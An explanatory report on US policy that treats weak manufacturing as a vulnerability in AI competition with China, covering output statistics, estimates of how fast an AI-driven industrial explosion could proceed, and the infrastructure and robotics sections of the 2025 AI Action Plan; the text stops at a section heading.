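# US policy treating weak manufacturing as a vulnerability in AI competition, 2024 to 2026

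## Why US policymakers came to see factories as part of AI competition

Between 2024 and 2026 the US government came to treat the country's shortage of factories, power equipment and robots as a weakness in its competition with China over artificial intelligence. Two administrations responded with subsidies for chip plants, government stakes in companies, tariffs, faster permits, new rules for connecting data centers to the grid and early steps toward a robotics policy. Such efforts to rebuild a country's capacity to make physical goods are called reindustrialization. Each measure also has purposes besides AI, such as jobs and defense, but they all rest on the claim that a country can lead the world in AI software and still fall behind because it cannot make enough chips, electrical transformers or machines. That claim would matter most if AI progress suddenly sped up, because demand for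 these goods could then grow faster than anyone could build factories to meet it.

### What the two countries are competing over

The phrase "AI competition" covers several contests. American and Chinese companies compete to train the most capable models, own the computing power that runs them and win users abroad. The two governments want to use AI in their economies and armed forces, and to shape the technical standards that other countries adopt.

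The US and China also have different theories of how a country wins, which Luong (2026) describes in *Two Loops*. The paper was written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The leading US labs bet that superior hardware will yield transformative models, and they mostly keep those models proprietary. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips, partly because of US export controls. Most of them publish their models, charge little and push for rapid use across the economy. In August 2025 China's State Council made widespread adoption the organizing principle of its "AI+ Initiative". Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it out of necessity.

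The United States has a wide lead in AI hardware. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Bank of America's estimate of the Chinese total was higher, at $98 billion. Grok 4, from the US company xAI, took roughly 33 times as much computation to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The models were much closer in quality, and in March 2026 Luong judged the best American ones to be only slightly ahead.

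Factories matter in AI competition because of what Luong calls the physical loop. A manufacturer installs an AI system on the production line, the line generates data that isn't available on the internet, engineers use the data to improve the system, and the better system then goes into more plants. In one factory in Guangdong, data from high-definition cameras helped AI improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. Small models running on modest hardware can do this kind of work, so export controls on advanced chips barely affect it. The Guangdong saving is modest, however, and Tang Jie, a cofounder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

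### How much each country makes

Statisticians measure manufacturing in two ways, which can give considerably different results. Gross output is the full value of what factories produce. Value added, as Our World in Data's *Manufacturing value added to GDP* defines it, is gross output minus the goods and services that producers use up. A plant that buys $80 of parts and sells a machine for $100 has a gross output of $100 but a value added of $20. If a domestic supplier made the parts, gross output counts them twice, once when the supplier sells them and again as part of the machine. This raises the total for a country like China, whose factories buy heavily from one another.

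The most recent comparison, *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026), reports World Bank figures for value added up to 2025. Advocates of reindustrialization more often quote gross output for 2020, as Tobin (2025) did in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*.

| Share of world manufacturing | Year | China | United States | Reported by |
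|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 2004 | under 10% | 22% | Aris |
| Value added | 2025 | about 28% | about 17% | Aris |
| Gross output | 2020 | 35% | 12% | Tobin |

China makes nearly three times as much as the United States by gross output and about 1.6 times as much by value added. Chinese state media give a slightly higher figure for China's share of global manufacturing value added. In *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world*, a commentary for the Xinhua news agency, Lyu and Chen (2026) put the 2025 share at nearly 30 percent and noted that China had been the largest manufacturer for 16 years running.

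China's rise has also slowed. Richard Baldwin, the economist whose work is the source of the 35 percent figure, examined newer data on gross output in *Is China Still the World’s Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* (2025). He found that China still produced more than the next eight countries combined in 2022, but that its share had levelled off after about 2015. Between 2020 and 2022, China's share fell by almost a percentage point while the US share rose by nearly half a point. Baldwin could not tell whether the US gain would last.

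For AI, the mix of goods a country makes matters more than its total output. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, tracks ten advanced industries. According to its *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026), China leads in seven of them, while the United States leads in IT and information services with 36.1 percent of world output. The combined share of advanced-industry output held by the OECD countries, a club of mostly rich economies, fell from 86 percent in 1995 to 58 percent in 2022. Their share fell by more than 40 percentage points in both basic metals and electrical equipment, which includes transformers, motors and batteries.

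### The argument for treating factories as an AI problem

Liza Tobin, who had worked on China policy in government, told the commission on February 6, 2025, that manufacturing is China's "key strategic advantage" and that Washington still underrates it. One danger, Tobin said, is that US arms makers rely on China for critical inputs, which leaves the country unready for a long war. Tobin also said that power "flows to those who control both code and steel" and warned that the United States could lose the next industrial revolution, in which AI changes how factories make things.

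Tobin took several proposals from a 2024 action plan by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that studies technological rivalry with China. In *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), SCSP rates China as the leader with high confidence and expects, with medium confidence, that the trend will keep favoring it. Other writers tied the argument more closely to robots. In *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research intern there argued that AI's impact will depend on what it can build rather than what it computes, and that Washington had chosen which industries to revive without asking how to run them competitively. Hudson Institute's *Embodied AI*, a policy memo from mid-2025, compares the contest over AI and robotics to the race for the atomic bomb and warns of sabotage through Chinese parts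 in American machines.

These authors differ in emphasis, but their case rests on four premises:

1. AI depends on physical goods.
2. Part of its economic and military value comes through machines.
3. China makes far more of those goods than the United States does.
4. A country cannot build the missing capacity quickly once it needs it.

**Dependence on physical goods.** Progress in AI requires chips, electricity and skilled people, as the Hudson Institute observes, and the first two depend on long supply chains. China refines 99.9 percent of the world's dysprosium, a rare earth used in capacitors for Nvidia's chips, so it could in principle restrict American chip supplies. Hudson concedes that China could not have done so in 2025 without hurting itself, because its own companies relied on smuggled Nvidia chips. It is less clear that manufacturing as a whole is what matters. The United States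 built its lead in computing power while making far less than China overall, largely with chips from Taiwanese factories. This suggests that the danger lies in a few inputs, which a country could secure without a general industrial revival.

AI needs machines to do physical work such as welding cars, driving trucks or holding a street in combat. Hudson cites labor shortages as one source of demand for robots, and Chinese military writers who see humanoid robots as a way to limit casualties in urban fighting on Taiwan. Countries also learn by using these machines. Michael Kuiken, the commission's vice-chair, described a "deployment gap" between the US and China in AI that controls machines, and said the gap had begun to compound, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. But a lead in software may decide the competition first. Hudson also argues in its memo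 that whichever nation wins the AI race will dominate downstream industries, including robotics. If so, a country short of factories should protect its lead in models and computing before anything else.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) explains how China's larger manufacturing output could also help it innovate. It says that "Innovation follows manufacturing". Key improvements often happen on the factory floor, and skills from one industry carry over into the next. The carmaker BYD, for example, began with cellphone batteries and moved on to vehicle batteries. Electric cars then helped drive advances in batteries and in the laser sensors that autonomous machines use. By this reasoning, a large industrial base would make each new industry easier to enter.

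Despite China's manufacturing volume, only 4 percent of its manufacturers had reached leading-edge capabilities as of 2022, and only 37 percent had reached even basic digitalization, according to Chinese state-affiliated sources cited by SCSP. The premise also compares China with the United States alone, but the United States, the eurozone and Japan together still account for about 37 percent of world value added.

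**Manufacturing capacity takes a long time to build.** Of the four premises, this one is the most relevant to a sudden acceleration in AI, because capacity that takes a decade to build would not be ready in time for a two-year race. Some historical evidence supports the premise. The United States took nearly a century to overtake British manufacturing, according to Tobin, and even China's exceptionally fast rise, from about 9 percent of world gross output to 35 percent, took 19 years. Labor is also a constraint. Tobin counted 600,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs in the United States and cited a projection of 2.1 million by 2030.

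Delay also gives a rival time to establish itself in a market. In *Testimony From Peter Harrell on Tools to Counter the CCP’s Industrial Policy*, Harrell (2026) told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese internet-connected vehicles had grown from low single digits to 20–25 percent of new sales within 18 to 24 months in Europe and other markets that did not restrict them. Harrell feared the same would happen with humanoid robots and cited drones as the precedent, since China had built the entire industrial ecosystem for them a decade earlier.

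Trade data give some reason to doubt that supply is so rigid. Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Share of U.S. Imports Has Plunged* (2026) reports that China's share of US imports fell from 21 percent in 2017 to 8 percent by late 2025, while total imports kept growing. Buyers evidently found other suppliers within a few years, but much of what those suppliers sold still contained Chinese inputs. Between 2017 and 2022, China's direct share of US imports fell by five percentage points, but its share of the value added in those imports fell only from 15.7 to 15.3 percent. It seems that final assembly can move fairly quickly while the production of materials and components stays in place. That is less reassuring for AI hardware, where the worry is about upstream inputs.

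Even if all four premises are true, they could support different policies. Tobin wanted domestic investment, export controls, trade barriers against China and preferential trade among democracies, and treated tariffs as only one tool. Hudson asked Washington to waive tariffs on robot parts from anywhere but China. Both positions are hard to reconcile with broad tariffs that raise the price of imported equipment for the factories the government hopes to attract.

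### Measures by date

In November 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission complained that the United States lacked "any coherent plan" for rebuilding its position. The government had by then taken a good many separate steps, under several laws and through several departments. The main ones from 2024 onwards include:

- **November 15, 2024:** The Commerce Department completed a subsidy award to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for its Arizona plants, under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds chip factories and research.
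- **January 14, 2025:** President Biden ordered agencies to make federal sites available for AI data centers.
- **April 1, 2025:** The Commerce Department opened an investigation of chip imports under Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.
- **July 4, 2025:** President Trump signed a tax law that raised the credit for investment in chip plants from 25 to 35 percent.
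- **July 10, 2025:** The Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth producer.
- **July 23, 2025:** The White House published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centers.
- **August 22, 2025:** The government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel.
- **September 2, 2025:** The Commerce Department opened a Section 232 investigation of robots and industrial machinery.
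- **October 23, 2025:** The energy secretary directed federal grid regulators to consider rules for connecting very large electricity customers.
- **January 14, 2026:** Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips.
- **September 16, 2026:** The House Select Committee on China held a hearing on import controls, at which Harrell testified.

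## Which physical limits would matter if AI progress suddenly sped up

A new chip plant or power line would help in a sudden acceleration only if it were ready in time and provided something scarce. The time available would depend on the speed of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Software could improve within months on existing machines, but chips, power plants and robots take longer to build.

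### How much AI research AI already does

AI systems already do a good deal of the work of developing AI, though people still direct it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that engineers merged in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Claude is still weaker at choosing which problems are worth working on.

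In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) adds that the share was under 1 percent in February and that Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own. Claude models rated the tasks, so the estimate is partly a self-assessment.

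Research as a whole has sped up much less than one might expect from the coding figures. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### What would run short in each phase

A takeoff could pass through three phases, which would overlap: a software phase, a hardware phase and a robot phase.

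In the software phase, AI systems write better AI software and run it on chips that companies already own, so no new factories are needed. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. The limits are computing power, which the AI researchers and their experiments compete for, and time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that many research steps must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they don't make any single experiment finish sooner.

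Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, still thinks that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion. Its timing would depend on how fast researchers improve the tools for dividing up work and combining the results. If those tools don't keep pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the explosion would come later, or progress would instead settle at a faster but steady rate. Hardly anyone has measured which outcome is likely.

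If AI progress suddenly sped up, physical limits would matter once companies needed more chips, data centers and power. An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, depends on several supply chains. A fab makes the processor, other plants make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data, and advanced packaging joins the two into one part. The finished accelerator then needs a building, transformers and electricity. A shortage of any one of these is a physical bottleneck, because it leaves the rest idle and limits how fast the whole system can grow. Fabs and large gas turbines both take years to obtain. Anthropic names chip fabrication and grid expansion among the things that could hold AI progress back, although it considers a stall unlikely.

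In the robot phase, AI and robots build more factories, robots and power plants, which are then used to build still more. This rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production is called an industrial explosion. Robots, their precision parts and the machine tools that make them would be scarce at the start. Electricity would probably become the tighter limit as production grew.

No robots yet reproduce through their own production chain. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes such robots from those made in conventional factories, and puts all of today's humanoids in the second group. For humanoids to match the human population by 2050, their number would have to grow by 73.5 percent a year from 2025, doubling about every 15 months. Conventional mass production could in principle achieve that, so a large robot population would not by itself show that an industrial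 explosion had begun.

### Forethought's estimate

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tried to estimate how fast the robot phase could go. They wrote it for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, and describe it as a rough note with tentative methods. They expect physical growth to start after the software explosion and to be slower at first. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research, and there is far less recorded data on how people do them. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

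Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI would direct human workers, using phones or other sensors to watch each worker, give advice in real time and coordinate large projects. They estimate a one-time, roughly tenfold rise in physical output. To get this figure, they multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs, then round down. The estimate seems optimistic because it treats labor as the main limit. Ten times the output would also need something like ten times the steel and electricity, which better advice to workers can't supply.

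The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories. A network of plants would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network could reproduce everything in it, though no single robot would copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble structures at great speed.

The central number is the initial doubling time of the robot factories, which is how long the stock of robots and other machinery takes to double at first. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI labor.

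Davidson and Hadshar put more trust in a method that compares the value of what factories produce with what the factories cost. In 2022, US manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and used it to produce about $2.6 trillion of value. (The paper has "billion" instead of "trillion", evidently by mistake.) If all of that value were new factories and machines, manufacturers would double their capital in about two years. The calculation leaves out the cost of labor, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running plants day and night would more than make up for this. Better management by AI might then shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. Their final estimate is a year or less.

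Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would earn back its cost in five months. They consider this calculation too simple because today's robot price is based on using space in an existing factory. Rapid growth would require new factories, and building them in weeks would be enormously expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the pay of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

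By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The paper's main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Growth would then accelerate, because manufacturers cut costs as they gain experience. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of production, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would cut the price of a humanoid from $100,000 to around $10,000. Davidson and Hadshar looked at similar data from many industries and expect the robot stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, a middle value, and the stock initially doubles every year, it would be 8 times larger after three years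 and 64 times larger after four and a half.

Some researchers think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison shows that complex things can reproduce quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that have to rebuild an entire economy.

### Objections to the estimate

Several readers challenged the paper in the comments on *The industrial explosion*, its online forum version. One objected that robots need raw materials, and that a new mine usually takes more than a decade from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and another 2.6 years to construct and start up. One of the authors agreed that materials deserved a longer investigation but gave three replies:

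- The calculation already covers mining in principle, because some of the machinery it counts could be digging ore.
- In the past, rising prices led companies to find new deposits and substitutes.
- A mine that takes three years to build doesn't force a three-year doubling time. Robots could double every year if builders opened eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle.

The last reply works only once growth is under way. For the first three years, the robots would depend on mines that already existed or that somebody had started earlier.

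*The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead or zinc would take two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings of the economy, as companies turned to poorer ores. Mining is such a small part of production that this would barely reduce overall growth. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's capital stock would largely exhaust the reserves. Averages like these don't capture bottlenecks in processing, such as China's dominance of dysprosium refining.

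Another reader proposed that energy limits how fast a factory could reproduce itself. A solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, so a solar-powered factory could not reproduce itself faster than that. Someone answered that this is true only of current panels, and that plants such as duckweed double far more quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts duckweed's doubling time at under 48 hours. But the early doublings would have to rely on current panels or other sources of power.

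Slow real-world trials are another difficulty. Trammell gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the project, somebody has to design, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. Davidson and Hadshar accept that some technologies may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments. Their initial one-year figure assumes no new physical technology, which avoids the problem, but the later acceleration depends on such technology. In the forum discussion, one of them guessed that a superintelligent AI might learn ten times as much from each robot it built.

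It is also unclear whether robots can do all the necessary work. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one advanced robot hand has 17 tactile sensors and another has 94. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that people have done skilled work through crude remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and that factories designed for machines would need less dexterity. This is plausible, although those factories would need their own trials.

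Davidson and Hadshar mostly set regulation aside. In a discussion of mining permits, one of them wrote that the post "assumes no human bottlenecks to simplify", so their one-year doubling time is an estimate of what is physically possible. They say people might choose to stop such growth, but expect wealth and military rivalry to create huge incentives to continue. Binder thinks that if one US state banned the robots, builders would move to the next, and that a delay of a few years means little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Such a delay matters a great deal to a government deciding how to speed up its permits.

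The doubling-time figures assume that all output goes into making more machines. Only about 20 percent of output goes to investment today. In the most consequential concession, one author acknowledged that at this rate each doubling would take five times as long, so a one-year doubling time would become five years.

### Other estimates

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, approached the problem through input-output tables, the government's record of what each industry buys from the others. The method asks how fast an economy could grow if it used everything it made to expand. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which sets out the model in detail, treats this as a problem in matrix algebra. In simplified notation:

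x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up as inputs, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. The largest g that satisfies the equation is the economy's maximum growth rate, and the doubling time is roughly 0.69 divided by g.

Allowing for mining and construction delays, the economy would double in about 14 months if factories worked at an emergency pace (a continuous growth rate of 0.59 a year) and in about 9 months if they never stopped (0.95 a year). If people consumed half of the output, Binder finds that doubling would take about 20 months.

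These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The US economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the shift to that mix. Machinery and metal production could double within months, because so little exists now. Energy production grows more slowly, since the sector is already large and each addition requires a lot of capital. Even if the country kept consumption at today's level and reinvested everything else, energy output could not double in the first two years after full automation. Under more realistic assumptions, with half of output reinvested and an average construction delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3.

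This is probably the most useful estimate for judging US policy, because it starts from the country's existing factories and power plants. But it assumes that robots can replace every worker from the first day, and that a planner directs investment where it does the most good.

Chip production may be harder to expand than the model implies. A commenter on part 1 argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck because the industry is extremely complex and has long lead times. The author was skeptical, because chips make up a small part of the capital the economy would need, but admitted that the model might miss a shortage by grouping chips into a larger sector. A small share of spending is weak evidence of safety, since the lack of even a cheap component can stop production.

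Some estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that robots could pay for their own replacement quickly enough to make doubling times of months possible. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates four to eight months once companies adapt their production methods to robots.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) are more cautious about the early years. Their study for Epoch AI assumes that human managers and workers run the factories, and leaves out robots that build robots. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but anything above 15 million would require unusual luck.

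The scarcest part in their analysis is the reducer, a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slower, stronger movement of a joint. Each humanoid in their design uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if robot makers bought them all. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not run short until production was far higher. Building a new factory takes about 6 to 9 months in China if spending is unlimited, and usually two years or more in Western countries, although a US car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months.

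Economists who study automation tend to expect slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" restrain it. When production needs many different tasks, and more of one can't easily make up for less of another, the slowest task limits total output. Their numbers are preliminary, and an earlier draft used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated, which Jones and Tonetti called the weak link in their own results. Binder answers that workers would move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people, but only if the displaced workers could learn that task.

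*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example with a much longer delay, in which AI can do a mental task after about 11.5 years and a physical one after about 92. The example assumes that physical work needs far more computation than mental work and that computing power grows by only about 20 percent a year. If computing power doubled annually, the 80-year gap would shrink to about 23 years.

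| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots and other machinery | About 1 year at first | Full automation, all output reinvested |
| *The AI industrial explosion part 1* | An economy already organized for growth | 9 to 14 months | Full automation, all output reinvested |
| *The AI industrial explosion part 2* | US energy output, starting from today | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | Full automation, half of output reinvested |
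| *The AI industrial explosion part 3* | An economy already organized for growth | 4 to 8 months | Production methods adapted to robots |
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly output of established robot types | 10 to 16 months | A surge in demand, factories run by people |

### Which delays matter: the critical path

Every project has a critical path, the sequence of steps that sets its finishing date. Shortening any other step saves no time. Suppose a company wants to build a gas power plant, and (to use invented figures) the permit takes 24 months and the turbine takes 48 months from order to operation. If the company starts both at once, the plant will be ready after 48 months, even if the permit time is cut to 6 months.

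If the company instead waits for its permit before ordering the turbine, perhaps because it doesn't want to risk the deposit, the permit and delivery times add up.

| Invented example | With a 24-month permit | With a 6-month permit | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company orders the turbine at the start | 48 months | 48 months | None |
| Company orders the turbine after the permit | 72 months | 54 months | 18 months |

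How much a slow permit delays a plant depends on what else the builder is waiting for and whether the waits can overlap. If the permit takes 24 months and the turbine takes 48, a company that starts both at once would have the plant ready after 48 months. Cutting the turbine wait to 18 months would reduce the total only to 24, because the company would still be waiting for the permit.

When a supplier has sold out, a policy that moves one customer up the queue moves another down. If a turbine factory can make only 50 machines a year, for example, giving one buyer priority lets that buyer's power plant open sooner, but the country gets no more power unless the factory expands or the turbine would otherwise have gone abroad.

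### What a head start is worth

Policies can also increase the stock of robots, machine tools or power plants that a country has when a takeoff begins. If that stock then keeps doubling, raising the starting amount by a fraction x gives a head start of log2(1 + x) times the doubling time.

A country that starts with 10 percent more robots is 0.14 of a doubling ahead. If the stock doubles every year, the country reaches each later level about 50 days sooner. If doubling takes four years, it reaches them about 200 days sooner. Starting with twice as many robots would put it one full doubling ahead. Conversely, Binder notes that when production doubles yearly, a two-year lead means four times the output.

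Small differences in growth rate can soon outweigh a head start. If one economy starts with 10 percent more robots than another but doubles its robots every 12 months while the other doubles every 11, the second would catch up after about 18 months. A policy that raises the number of robots once may therefore be worth less than one that permanently shortens the time needed to build a factory, provided growth lasts long enough for the difference to build up.

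The formula applies only to things that help make more of themselves, as robots and machine tools can, at least in combination. It doesn't apply to a stockpile of transformers, though the stockpile may remove a bottleneck while it lasts. If electricity were the limit, 10 percent more robots wouldn't give the full benefit.

### Three possible timescales

The value of a factory or a faster permit depends on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period from when AI-driven research sharply accelerates progress until that rapid progress ends. Nobody can confidently predict its length, so this section covers three cases.

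- **Under two years.** Most of the change would happen in software, on chips that already existed. Some participants in the forum discussion expect exactly this, with AI becoming vastly more capable before industry has grown much. The country would have to rely on the fabs, power plants and robots that were running or nearly finished when the takeoff began. It could convert car plants and run existing factories for longer hours, but a Western factory started on the first day would probably open too late. Policies would matter only through what they had already produced.
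- **Two to five years.** Data centers, power plants and robot factories that companies had started before the takeoff would come into use, as would some that they started early in it. US energy output might double once toward the end of the period, if robots could do the work. This is the case in which lead times matter most, because cutting a year from the critical path could decide whether a project contributes at all.
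- **More than five years.** Companies could respond to the takeoff itself with new fabs, mines and suppliers, and could train workers for them. A one-time addition to the starting stock would count for less, and the speed at which the country could keep expanding its industry would count for more. There would also be time to correct policies that had failed.

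## What the 2025 AI Action Plan says about infrastructure and manufacturing

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. It was his administration's fullest statement on AI up to then. CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI*, a summary from a research center at Georgetown University, lists three officials as the writers of the 23-page plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser.

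The plan is a set of nonbinding policy goals, according to McDermott's *White House releases ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients. Trump put parts of it into effect by signing three executive orders the day it was released. They dealt with permits for data centers, exports of American AI and political bias in the models the government buys, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The rest depended on later orders, or on agencies writing rules, changing the terms of grants or asking the public for information.

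The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* web page lists 30 topics under three pillars. The first covers innovation, from deregulation to scientific data, and the second covers infrastructure. The third covers diplomacy and security, mainly selling American AI to allies while keeping advanced chips from adversaries.

In AGORA's archived copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), 21 bullet points in the second part are about building AI infrastructure or training people to build it, and two in the first part are about manufacturing. These 23 make up about a fifth of the plan's recommendations.

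### Permits, power, chips and workers

The infrastructure part of the plan claims that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. It says environmental permitting and other regulations make it almost impossible to build fast enough. The table below groups the recommendations by subject and includes the two on manufacturing.

| Subject | Recommendation | Who was to act | Means |
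|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental reviews | Exempt routine data center work from full review | Each relevant agency | New categorical exclusions |
| Permit schedules | Extend the FAST-41 process to all eligible data center and related energy projects | Nobody named | Existing program |
| Water permits | Explore a nationwide permit for data centers | Nobody named | Study, then perhaps a general permit |
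| Pollution laws | Streamline or reduce regulations | Nobody named | Rule changes |
| Federal land | Find sites for data centers and their power plants | Agencies with large landholdings | Direction to agencies |
| Foreign equipment | Keep adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure | Nobody named | None stated |
| Speed of reviews | Use AI to help with environmental reviews | More agencies, through an Energy Department project | Existing program |
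| Electric grid | Stabilize it, use it better and expand it | Nobody named | None stated |
| Chip factories | Remove "extraneous" conditions on subsidies and streamline regulations | Commerce and other agencies | Grant conditions, rule changes |
| Chip research | Ensure that funding speeds the use of AI in chipmaking | Commerce | Review of grant programs |
| Secure data centers | Set standards for sites that can resist foreign governments' attacks, and adopt more classified computing | Defense, Commerce, intelligence agencies and the National Security Council | Technical standards |
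| Skilled trades | Identify scarce occupations, expand training and apprenticeships | Labor, Commerce, Education, Energy and the National Science Foundation | Grants, guidance, partnerships |
| Manufacturing technology | Invest in new production methods | Defense, Commerce, Energy and the National Science Foundation | Existing grants and purchasing powers |
| Robots and drones | Identify supply-chain problems | Commerce | Meetings with industry |

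A categorical exclusion is a class of actions that an agency has found normally do little environmental harm. Projects in that class can skip the longer reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, including many permits. Under FAST-41, a program created by a 2015 transportation law, federal agencies coordinate the permits a large project needs and publish a schedule for them.

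The recommendations on chips and skilled trades are the closest to instructions, because they name a department and give it a task that outsiders could check. The permit recommendations describe specific tasks but mostly don't name an agency to do them. Trump's permitting order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), assigns most of those tasks to named agencies.

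The grid recommendations are mainly aspirations. The White House wanted to keep power plants from closing early, use backup generators at peak times, carry more electricity on existing lines and find ways for large customers to cut their use when the grid is strained. It also wanted to connect "dispatchable" power sources, which can run on demand, as quickly as possible. These are sensible ways to get more out of the existing grid, and some could work within months. But the plan assigns none of them to an agency and has no recommendation for making more transformers or turbines.

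### Robots and manufacturing

The first part of the plan calls for "a new industrial renaissance" in which the United States and trusted allies become world-class makers of robots, drones and self-driving cars, but the two recommendations that follow are modest by comparison.

One of the AI Action Plan's recommendations is for four agencies to invest in manufacturing technology through programs they already run. The programs include research grants for small businesses, CHIPS Act research funds and Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government pay companies to expand production needed for national defense. The plan doesn't specify how much to invest or which technologies to prioritize.

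The other recommendation is for the Commerce Department to bring companies and officials together to identify supply-chain challenges in making robots and drones. The plan assigns this job to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which mostly deals with communications policy. The meetings might identify parts such as the reducers that limit humanoid robot production, but someone would still have to pay for new factories to make them.

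The plan also recommends that agencies invest in automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely. This recommendation isn't about manufacturing, but it may matter more in an AI takeoff, because physical experiments could slow AI-driven research and laboratories that ran day and night would reduce some of the delay. In CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), a collection of comments by the think tank's analysts, Sujai Shivakumar objected that total US spending on self-driving laboratories was below $50 million, while Canada had committed $200 million to a single research hub. The National Science Foundation has since announced a $400 million network of programmable laboratories, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

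### What carried over from the Biden administration

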